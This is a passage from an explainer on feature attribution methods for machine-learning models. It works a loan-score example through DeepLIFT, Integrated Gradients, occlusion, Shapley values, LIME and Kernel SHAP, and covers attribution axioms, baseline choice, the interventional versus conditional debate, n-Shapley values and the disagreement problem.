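Networks A and B give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. DeepLIFT compares this input with a reference, here (0, 0). In A, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves each contribution and credits x1 with 1.5 and x2 with −0.5. In B, the outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT keeps the full contributions and credits x1 with 2 and x2 with −1. LRP also gives different credits for the two networks, while Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

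Because A and B are always equal, a network that computes A − B always outputs zero. Yet at (3, 1) DeepLIFT gives −0.5 to x1 and 0.5 to x2, although neither input can affect the output. Someone studying how a particular network does its arithmetic might accept this. It is harder to accept in an explanation of a loan decision, because two training runs can produce the same function with different weights, and DeepLIFT could then explain the same decision differently.

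Two older backward methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, do worse on network A. They give x2 zero credit at every input, although raising x2 often lowers the output.

### Taking features away

Removal methods need no access to the inside of f. The simplest, *occlusion*, sets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

φ_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to x′_i).

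For images, the usual procedure is to slide a patch across the picture and record how much the score falls at each position. For the loan applicant, removing x1 lowers the score from 3 to 0, and removing x2 lowers it from 3 to 1. The attribution is therefore (3, 2), which is correct for an applicant who wants to know how much the score would fall without one feature if the other stayed the same. It matches gradient times input only because the loan score is linear in each feature when the other is fixed and the baseline is zero.

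The 3 and the 2 add up to 5 because removing either feature removes the 2 points they share, so occlusion counts those points twice. Occlusion can also miss a contribution entirely. If f(x1, x2) is the larger of x1 and x2, and both are 1, then removing either one leaves the output at 1. Occlusion therefore gives each feature a score of 0, although removing both would lower the output to 0.

*Shapley values* avoid both errors by considering every order in which the features could arrive. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. For the loan applicant there are two orders:

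| Order of arrival | Points added by x1 | Points added by x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 | 2 |
| x2, then x1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

Whichever feature arrives last collects the 2 shared points, so on average each gets one of them. The attribution (2, 1) suits a reader who wants an account of all 3 points, with nothing counted twice. For n features, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

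where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, and |S| is the size of the set. The value function v(S) gives the output of f when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i in a random order.

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^n sets, which is generally impractical above about 20 features. Software therefore samples orders at random or, as in TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to get exact answers quickly. Sampling takes a lot of computation for images. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, so a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

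Splitting shared points equally is a convention, and it can hide differences between features. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Any other pair of values would also get equal shares. This split is defensible because neither feature produces anything alone, but it doesn't reflect the difference between 10 and 0.1.

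Kumar and colleagues also show that a Shapley value may not tell a person how to improve their score. With f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² and x normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 1, the average output is 0. A person at x = 1 scores 2, so x has a Shapley value of 2. That person might conclude that a higher x would raise the score further, but 2 is the maximum. The gradient at x = 1 is 0, which correctly indicates that a small change in x would not raise the score.

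### Five axioms, and who satisfies them

Researchers cannot look up the true attribution for a complicated model. When an attribution looks odd, Sundararajan and colleagues point out, it is hard to know whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. They therefore judge methods by *axioms*, properties that any good attribution should have:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).
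- *Sensitivity*: if x and x′ differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom, often called *dummy*, gives zero to any feature that f does not depend on.
- *Implementation invariance*: two models that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- *Linearity*: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.
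- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output of f, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal attributions.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
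| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Occlusion | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley values, single baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

LRP resembles DeepLIFT here, except that its attributions add up to f(x) itself, so it is complete only if the baseline output is zero. "No" means that a method breaks the axiom in at least some cases.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both pass every test in the table, but they can give different attributions. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each feature 1/2 because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective". For max(x1, x2) at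 (1, 1) with the same baseline, Integrated Gradients is undefined. The two features are equal all along the straight line, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that the slopes do not exist there.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain geometrically how Integrated Gradients relates to Shapley values. The baseline and the input are opposite corners of a box. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal between them, while Shapley values average over all the routes along the edges. If each feature changes in many small steps instead of all at once, the random routes approach the diagonal, and for a smooth f the Shapley values converge to Integrated Gradients.

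Further axioms can settle the choice, but different axioms select different methods. *Proportionality* requires that if f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's credit is proportional to its value. For the cube of x1 + x2 at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, the required ratio of five to one, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. *Demand monotonicity* requires that if f never decreases as a feature increases, increasing that feature never reduces its credit. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality along with linearity, dummy, symmetry and indifference to units of measurement. If demand monotonicity replaces proportionality, the only such method is single-baseline Shapley values.

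Such proofs need care. The 2017 paper claimed that Integrated Gradients was the only symmetric method among those that collect slopes along a single path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that other researchers found counterexamples, and they restore the result by also requiring indifference to units, so that a temperature gets the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. (Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem for SHAP uses a different set of properties.)

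Not every axiom is obviously desirable, either. Kumar and colleagues single out additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of models. They quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" but less innocuous than the other Shapley axioms.

### Compared with what?

Changing the baseline changes which difference in score the method explains. If the bank compares the applicant at (1, 1) with someone at (1, 0), who has the same income but the worst repayment record, the applicant scores only 2 points higher, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both attribute all 2 points to x2. If the bank instead uses someone at (0.5, 0.5), who scores 1, the difference is again 2 points, but both methods attribute 1.25 to x1 and 0.75 to x2.

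Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful. A bank that wants to tell a rejected applicant what they could do differently can choose a baseline with the same age as the applicant. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change.

Photographs and sentences rarely have such an obvious point of comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a list of zeros in place of each word's embedding. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because someone could subtly alter a picture of a microscope until a network gave it a score of zero for "elephant". Attributions computed against that baseline would reflect the altered picture as well as the photograph being explained.

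With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels zero attribution, because its formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, the difference between the pixel and the baseline. A cat's black fur therefore gets no credit even if the network relies on it. Sarpong and Commey cite a finding by Sturmfels and colleagues that replacing a zero baseline with an average one can reverse the sign of most features' attributions.

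One way to avoid a single arbitrary baseline is to average over many, for instance ones drawn from the training data. Two features that f treats alike can then get different attributions even when their values are equal. Suppose f = x1 + x2, each feature is either 1 or 2, and the case to explain is (2, 2). If x1 is 2 in nine baselines out of ten and x2 is 2 in only one out of ten, then x1 gets an attribution of 0.1 and x2 gets 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that it makes sense because the unusual value does more to explain why the output is above average. Their reply is convincing if the question is why this case differs from the average one.

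### When features move together

A distribution of baselines raises another problem, because real features are often correlated. To compute v(S), the method must fill in the features outside S, and there are two main ways to do it. The *interventional* value function keeps the known features fixed and draws the others from the data without regard to them:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The *conditional* value function draws the others only from cases that match the known features:

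v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Here E means the average, x_S the known values and X_rest the unknown features. The two agree when the features are independent.

Janzing and colleagues use a small example to show how they differ. Let f(x1, x2) = x1, so that the model does not use x2. In the data, each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 always equals x1. The output for (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to explain.

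| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 alone | 1 | 1 |
| x2 alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two value functions differ only in the third row, where x2 is known to be 1. The conditional value function then sets x1 to 1 as well, while the interventional one still gives x1 a 50% chance of being 1. With the interventional value function, x1 adds 1/2 whether it comes first or last, so it gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0. With the conditional one, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4.

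### True to the model or true to the data?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule. Because the conditional averages are hard to compute, they suggested estimating them by assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to using the interventional rule. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional rule should define SHAP. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the program. A person's income and repayment record may influence each other or share a cause, but each number entered is a separate cause of the program's output, and anyone can change one without changing the rest. Explaining the program means working out what such changes would do, which the interventional rule measures. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional averages.

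The conditional rule also appears to break the dummy axiom, since x2 gets credit even though the model ignores it. Janzing and colleagues explain that Shapley's theorem applies to the value function v, not the model f. The conditional v does depend on x2, so the theorem still holds, but it no longer guarantees that a feature the model ignores gets no credit.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing on real data. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes in 442 patients, and it used only three of ten features. When they applied the conditional rule directly to the training data, it also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that this could make a model in a fairness audit seem to rely on a feature it doesn't use.

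They also found the rule very sensitive to noise. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements, knowing one measurement identifies the patient, so the first feature added gets all the credit. Every feature then gets an equal share, whatever the model does. Treating similar values as equal helps, but nobody knows how similar they should be to count as equal. This second complaint is about estimation, so a better model of the data would weaken it but would not address the complaint about unused features.

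The objection to the interventional rule is that it runs f on impossible inputs. In the two-feature example, it evaluates f at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Another model, f(x1, x2) = x2, gives the same output as the original on every possible input, yet the interventional rule now gives all the credit to x2. The conditional rule gives 1/4 to each feature for both models.

Kumar and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which an analyst adds a third feature that is the product of two others. Varying this feature separately makes f extrapolate to combinations absent from its training data, and the resulting outputs affect the explanation of even an ordinary case. A dishonest developer can exploit this by making a model behave well only on the artificial inputs.

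They call the choice between the two rules a catch-22 because they think the conditional rule is no better. It requires a separate model of how the features are related, and the scores it gives depend on which features the analyst lists. In the example, x1 gets 1/2 if it is listed alone, 1/4 if x2 is also listed, and 1/6 if the list includes one more copy. Two auditors could therefore report different amounts of influence for the same sensitive feature in the same model.

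Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that neither rule is wrong and that the choice depends on the purpose. In the first of two supporting experiments, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each rule, then set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The test nearly guarantees this result, because for a linear model with coefficients β_i, the interventional value is β_i times the feature's difference from its average, which is exactly how much the prediction (here, the log odds of default) changes when the feature is set to the average. The interventional value still answers the applicant's question, since only features that the model uses can change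 its decision.

Chen and colleagues' other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. But they also found that the elastic net, a less sparse model, spreads credit among correlated genes by itself, so a biologist may be able to change the model and keep the interventional rule. They say that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI.

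The conditional rule can also help find proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on American health survey data to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. The conditional rule still gave body mass index some credit, because the model used waist circumference and other features related to it. If the omitted feature were race, an auditor would want to know that the model used related features, but the result would mislead someone who took it as evidence that race was an input.

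Some researchers try to settle the matter with causal knowledge. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom so that it can use only the orders in which causes arrive before their effects. If x1 causes x2 in the example, x1 always arrives first and gets the whole 1/2. Kumar and colleagues object that the answer then depends heavily on how much the analyst already knows. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) counts a feature's total effect, including its effect through changes in other features, and reports the direct and indirect parts separately. Both methods need causal knowledge that f does not contain.

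Researchers have not settled on a common standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while Sarpong and Commey list the interventional version as the default in Kernel SHAP and report that TreeSHAP offers both. A non-zero SHAP value may therefore mean that the model uses the feature, or only that the feature is correlated with one the model uses.

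## Are attributions explanation models too?

Lundberg and Lee turn an attribution such as (2, 1) into a model by making each number the coefficient of a digit in the simplified input:

g(z′) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + φ2·z2 + … + φM·zM.

Here M is the number of digits, zi is 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if it is removed, and φ0 is the value of g when every feature is removed. For the loan applicant, the list (2, 1) becomes g = 0 + 2·z1 + 1·z2. This g has a value for each of the four strings, which anyone can compare with the output of f.

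### Six methods in one form

Lundberg and Lee call any method with a g of this form an *additive feature attribution method* and place six earlier methods in the class. LIME fits such a g directly. DeepLIFT's attributions add up to f(x) minus the output for the reference input, so using the reference output as φ0 gives a g that equals f at the case being explained. Lundberg and Lee treat LRP as a special case of DeepLIFT, so it also belongs to the class.

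The other three methods estimate Shapley values. Shapley regression values retrain the model on every subset of the features and compare the predictions. Shapley sampling values avoid the retraining by filling in removed features from the training data. Quantitative input influence is a broader framework that includes a nearly identical sampling method.

Any list of M numbers can serve as the coefficients of some g, so it is easy to qualify for this class, and choosing which list to use is the more interesting problem.

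### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee narrow the choice with three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: g equals f for the original input. This is completeness under another name.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is already absent from the original input, such as a word that a review does not contain, gets zero. The loan applicant's string is 11, so this property has no effect there.
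- *Consistency*: suppose f changes so that adding feature i to any set of kept features raises the output by at least as much as before. Then φi must not fall.

They prove that, for a given mapping h_x from strings to real inputs, only Shapley values have all three properties. Any other method in the class must violate local accuracy or consistency. LIME can violate local accuracy even in the loan example. When each removed feature halves a string's weight, LIME's g gives the applicant about 2.8 points instead of 3.

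The theorem adapts a 1985 result by Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry. Lundberg and Lee drop symmetry as redundant, but attributions computed with a fixed order of arrival also satisfy the three properties as they state them. If x1 always arrives first, the attributions are (1, 2). These add up to 3 and are consistent because each is one of the increases that the consistency condition compares. Symmetry excludes this method, since for f = x1·x2 the same order would give x2 all the credit.

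Consistency also requires two models that agree on every string to have equal attributions, because the condition then holds in both directions. For example, the model x1 + 2·x1·x2² has the same outputs as the loan score at all four corners of the square, so both have Shapley values (2, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (2, 1) for the loan score but about (1.67, 1.33) for the second model, because it uses the slopes between the corners. Someone who cares about what f does between the corners has a reason to reject consistency, and with it the argument that Shapley values are the only choice.

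Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as Shapley values do. In one story, three men score 5, 4 and 0 on a quiz and together earn $5 because their best score is 5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In the other, a sickness score is 5 with either fever or cough, but 2 with both. The most common answers, from 52 people for the quiz and 30 for the sickness score, agreed much better with SHAP than with the alternatives. This is evidence that Shapley values match people's sense of how to share credit, but not that g approximates f, because the participants did not have to predict the output for any other string.

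### Shapley values from a regression

LIME's regression gives different coefficients for different weights, and Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights produce Shapley values. The regression has no complexity penalty, and a string with s ones gets the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of strings with s ones. When s is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. This forces g to equal f both when every feature is removed and when every feature is kept.

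For the loan applicant, the infinite weights require φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 3. The strings 10 and 01 each have a weight of 1/2, and f gives 1 and 0 for them. The regression therefore minimises

½·(1 − φ1)² + ½·(0 − φ2)², with φ2 = 3 − φ1.

The minimum is at φ1 = 2 and φ2 = 1, the same attribution as averaging over the two orders of arrival.

*Kernel SHAP* runs this regression on a sample of strings. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it reached a similar accuracy with fewer runs of f than sampling orders of arrival required.

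Unlike LIME's weights, which fall steadily as more features are removed, these weights are as high for an almost empty input as for an almost complete one. With four features, a string has a weight of 1/4 if it keeps one feature, 1/8 if it keeps two and 1/4 if it keeps three.

### Eight methods as local approximations

Han and colleagues unify a different set of methods, using approximation instead of addition. In their framework, an analyst chooses a class G of readable models, a loss ℓ, and a neighbourhood Z, which is a distribution of random alterations ξ to the case x. The explanation is

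g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over Z.

The average loss must be zero only when f and g agree on all the altered inputs. Squared error between the outputs meets this condition. For gradient methods, Han and colleagues use the *gradient-matching loss*,

ℓ = ‖∇f − ∇g‖²,

which compares the slopes of f and g as ξ varies. It meets the condition up to a constant, since two functions with the same slopes can still differ by a fixed amount.

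A linear g has the same slopes everywhere, but the slopes of f vary across the neighbourhood. The constant that best fits a varying quantity in squared error is its average, so the best coefficients for g are the average slopes of f. SmoothGrad averages these slopes over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients averages them along the line from the baseline to the input.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
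|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | x plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | x times a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | x times a random number that approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | x with random features set to zero, weighted by LIME's kernel | Squared error |
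| Kernel SHAP | x with random features set to zero, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Occlusion | x with one feature set to zero | Squared error |

C-LIME is a variant of LIME that adds noise to continuous features instead of removing them.

Occlusion fits the framework less well than the others. Its g approximates how far the output falls when a feature is removed, not the output itself. For the loan applicant, g gives 3 for the string 10, while f gives 1.

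### No free lunch

Han and colleagues prove that no explanation is good in every neighbourhood unless G contains a model as complex as f. They define d(f, G) as the smallest worst-case loss that any g in G can achieve over all inputs. Even if an explanation g fits one neighbourhood of a case well, its worst loss is at least d(f, G) in some other neighbourhood of the same case. To prove this, they find the input where g's loss is largest and use the straight line from the case to that input as the new neighbourhood.

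In the loan example, every linear g is wrong by at least 0.5 on at least one corner of the square. Adding the outputs for 00 and 11 and subtracting those for 10 and 01 gives 2 for f and 0 for any linear g. The sizes of g's four errors must therefore total at least 2, so the largest is at least 0.5.

The theorem supports Han and colleagues' practical conclusion that nobody can identify the best explanation without first choosing a neighbourhood. It does not rule out an explanation that is accurate near the case being explained, because the neighbourhood in the proof may extend across the whole input space.

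### Should an explanation recover a linear model?

Han and colleagues propose a test called *model recovery* for choosing among the methods. If f is simple enough to belong to G, a method should be able to return f exactly. Suppose f = 3·x1 + x2 and the case is (1, 10). The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return (3, 1), the coefficients of f. With a baseline of zero, the other five methods fail the test because they return (3, 10), each coefficient times the feature's value.

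Han and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous data. They also show that a small change to the loss would let Integrated Gradients pass, by turning it into an average slope that isn't multiplied by the input. Methods that set features to zero can also miss how a function varies between zero and the input. For example, if f = sin(πx) and x = 1, the output is 0 whether x is kept or removed. For binary data, Han and colleagues recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion. They find none of the eight methods suitable for discrete data with more than two values.

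The test is reasonable for finding the rates at which features affect the output, but less convincing for finding how much each feature contributed, since x2 supplied 10 of the 13 points. Lundberg and Lee treat the contribution as the right answer, so the SHAP values for this f are also (3, 10) if the features are independent and average zero.

Han and colleagues checked their results on two datasets. One, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 records with 20 features for predicting life expectancy. The other, from the credit-scoring company FICO, has 9,871 applications for home equity lines of credit (HELOC), with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant kept payments less than 90 days overdue. They trained a linear or logistic model and three neural networks on each dataset and explained predictions for 100 random test cases.

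Standard software for seven of the methods gave explanations very similar to those from the framework. On the linear WHO model, SmoothGrad and the gradient recovered the coefficients, and the other five methods returned the coefficients multiplied by the inputs. These two experiments mainly confirm that the software behaves as the mathematics predicts.

In the third experiment, the researchers altered the features that each method ranked lowest and recorded how much the prediction changed. If a ranking is good, the prediction should change little. The methods that did best were those whose own neighbourhood resembled the alteration. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the researchers set the features to zero, and SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise.

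### Where the two accounts part

The two accounts cover different methods. Lundberg and Lee's class includes DeepLIFT and LRP, but Han and colleagues exclude them because they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. An approximation to f depends only on f's outputs, so it cannot differ between two such networks. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule converges to Integrated Gradients when the change from the reference is small, so the difference can be small in practice. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient are among Han and colleagues' eight methods but not Lundberg and Lee's six, and their attributions generally do not add up to the prediction.

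LIME is in both groups, although Han and colleagues deny that its g truly approximates a continuous f, because g takes only ones and zeros. The same objection applies to Kernel SHAP and occlusion. By Han and colleagues' own definition, then, three of the eight methods approximate f only when f itself takes binary inputs.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, go further and argue that Shapley values do not approximate f locally. Shapley values depend on the coordinates of the case, not on how f behaves around it. In the loan example, changing f everywhere except at the four corners, even right next to (1, 1), would leave the attribution at (2, 1).

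Much of this dispute is about the word "local". Han and colleagues count any distribution of altered inputs as a neighbourhood, even one that includes the input with every feature removed, while Bordt and von Luxburg mean inputs close to the case. Kernel SHAP fits a g to outputs of f, but most of those outputs may come from inputs far from the case, so a reader should not treat its coefficients as slopes.

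### A model or a balanced account?

A sceptic can accept the regression and still deny that an attribution is a model. If φ0 is the baseline output and the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the case and φ0, then g must equal f at the baseline and at the case. Any attributions with the right sum meet this condition, including (3, 0) and (100, −97) in the loan example. Local accuracy is therefore no evidence about whether g approximates f anywhere else. In that example, g = 2·z1 + 1·z2 is exact for 00 and 11, where the regression weights force it to be, but 1 point too high for both 10 and 01.

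Lecture slides on *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation)*, from the course Interpretable Machine Learning, contain enough numbers to make the same check on real data. A random forest predicts bike rentals from humidity, temperature and wind speed. Its average prediction is 4,515, and its prediction for one day is 2,573. The Shapley values for that day are 34 for humidity, −1,654 for temperature and −322 for wind speed, which add up to the total difference of −1,942. The slides also list the forest's average output for all eight combinations of known features. The additive g matches two of these, as it must, and is too low for the other six by 84 to 226 rentals. These errors are modest next to the total difference, so g is also a fair approximation of the forest for this prediction.

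Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, raise the stronger objection that the explanations of different predictions do not together form one additive model of f. In an additive model, a given value of x1 always contributes the same amount, but a Shapley value for x1 can also depend on the other features. The loan applicant at (1, 1) gets 2 points for x1, while an applicant at (1, 0) gets only 1 point for the same income, so each applicant has a different g.

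One remedy is to average the Shapley values for each value of a feature. If applicants are spread evenly over the square, this gives 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, which predicts only 2 points for the applicant who scores 3. The other is to train an additive model directly on the outputs of f, which makes it an ordinary global surrogate. Tan and colleagues found that additive models trained this way were generally the most accurate additive explanations. Trees and other explanations that include interactions tended to be even more accurate, although machine-learning practitioners in the paper's user study made better use of the additive ones.

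So an attribution can be turned into a model, but one that covers few inputs. SHAP's g is defined only on the strings of ones and zeros for one case, and the regression makes it the closest additive fit under a particular set of weights. It gives no prediction for an applicant at (0.5, 0.5), and a reader cannot tell from the list of attributions alone how large g's errors are.

### Adding the interactions back

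The errors disappear if g has a term for every interaction. For the loan applicant, the full model is

g = 0 + 1·z1 + 0·z2 + 2·z1·z2,

which gives all four outputs exactly. The coefficient for the pair is what remains of the output after subtracting the smaller effects: 3 − 1 − 0 = 2. Bordt and von Luxburg extend this subtraction to any number of features. The term for a set of features S is

f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L), summed over every subset L of S,

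where v is the value function. If someone repeats the calculation for every applicant, the terms become the functions x1 and 2·x1·x2, which together are the original formula.

The Shapley value of a feature is its own term, plus half of every pairwise interaction term that includes it, a third of every three-way term, and so on. For x1 this is 1 + ½·2 = 2, and for x2 it is 0 + ½·2 = 1. The list of Shapley values summarizes the full model, and different models can have the same summary. For example, 2·x1 + x2 has no interaction but also gives (2, 1) at (1, 1). A feature can even get a value of zero when it takes part in several strong interactions whose effects cancel.

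Bordt and von Luxburg define a series of explanations between these extremes, called *n-Shapley values*, which assign a number to every group of up to n features. They are ordinary Shapley values when n = 1 and the full model when n equals the number of features. If f is a *generalised additive model* (GAM), a sum of functions of at most n features each, the n-Shapley values recover those functions exactly. This holds for the interventional value function even when the features are correlated, but for the conditional one only when they are independent.

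So ordinary SHAP values recover any GAM without interactions, including linear models. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that Kernel SHAP fails to recover a linear model, because they compare a single attribution with a coefficient. For f = 3·x1 + x2, the attribution of 10 at x2 = 10 is not the coefficient 1. Across many cases, however, the attributions for x2 follow the line x2, which is that feature's part of f. Bordt and von Luxburg confirmed this on a GAM trained to predict travel outcomes from the Folktables data. The Kernel SHAP values for one feature fell almost exactly on the GAM's learned curve, a step function with zero gradient nearly everywhere.

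An exact explanation of a model with ten features can need 1,023 terms, and high-order interactions are hard to estimate. In a test with artificial functions, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken too many samples. On real data, the amount of interaction varied greatly. A random forest that predicted income relied on very high-order interactions, while GAMs without interactions predicted fairly well on four datasets.

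*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a wider range of explanations, both local and global. Functional ANOVA is a statistical technique that splits a function into a constant, the effects of single features and the effects of groups of features. In the paper's framework, explanations differ in which distribution they use to fill in features and how they treat higher-order interactions.

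### Why methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanations of the same prediction conflict. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84 per cent had encountered such conflicts in their work. The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on tables, text and images. They used enough samples for the explanations to settle, so random sampling cannot account for much of the disagreement.

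For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on whether the features were super-pixels or individual pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 across super-pixels, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

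Han and colleagues' framework explains the main pattern in the tables. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The gradient and SmoothGrad return rates, while the other two return contributions. A method of each kind can disagree even when neither is wrong. For f = 3·x1 + x2 at (1, 10), x1 ranks first by rate and x2 ranks first by contribution.

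The pattern does not fully hold on other data. On text, all four gradient-based methods gave fairly similar rankings, and on images, the other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly. Krishna and colleagues also found at least as much disagreement on neural networks as on logistic regression. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so the methods may make different errors. Differences in neighbourhood and units therefore explain some disagreements, but not necessarily all.

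Practitioners often settle these conflicts by habit. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, people chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation that exposes a fault, such as a classifier's reliance on the word "Posting", will look wrong to anyone who expects the model to use sensible features.

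Sarpong and Commey argue that "Which one is correct?" is usually the wrong question to ask about two conflicting attributions. They trace many conflicts to five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit through a network. If two analysts report these choices, a reader can at least tell whether their explanations answer the same question.

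*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets developers control the amount of disagreement while they train f. This may help a developer who is still building a model, but it changes the model. It cannot help someone with an existing black box decide which explanation to believe, and two methods that agree may still both be wrong.

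## What is being explained, and can an approximation explain it?

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum*. People who ask for an explanation of the loan score f(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x1·x2 could have four different explananda in mind. For the applicant at (1, 1), who wants to know why the score was 3, it is one prediction. For a regulator who wants to know how scores vary between applicants, it is the target model's behaviour over a range of inputs. For an engineer who wants to know what steps the bank's program goes through, it is the model's internal computation. For an economist who wants to know why some borrowers repay and others don't, it is the real-world phenomenon that the model represents.

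A model's behaviour is easy to confuse with its computation. A program could add x1 to 2·x1·x2, or it could work out 1 + 2·x2 first, then multiply by x1. Both programs give every applicant the same score, so nobody can tell them apart from their outputs. Because surrogates such as TREPAN and LIME work from outputs alone, they can explain a model's behaviour, either everywhere or near a single case, but not its computation.

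An attribution explains the difference between one prediction and the baseline output. Most attributions depend only on the function f. DeepLIFT and LRP also depend on how the model computes f, but they still list only credits for the inputs and leave out the intermediate steps.

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that understanding a decision requires some understanding of the trained model that made it. Someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming knows why the Earth is warming but cannot work out what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, because the answer depends on how the atmosphere behaves. Someone who learns only that income was the main reason for a loan decision is in the same position. Páez takes the ability to answer such what-if questions as a sign of understanding, and concludes that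 even someone who cares about a single decision needs a surrogate for the whole model.

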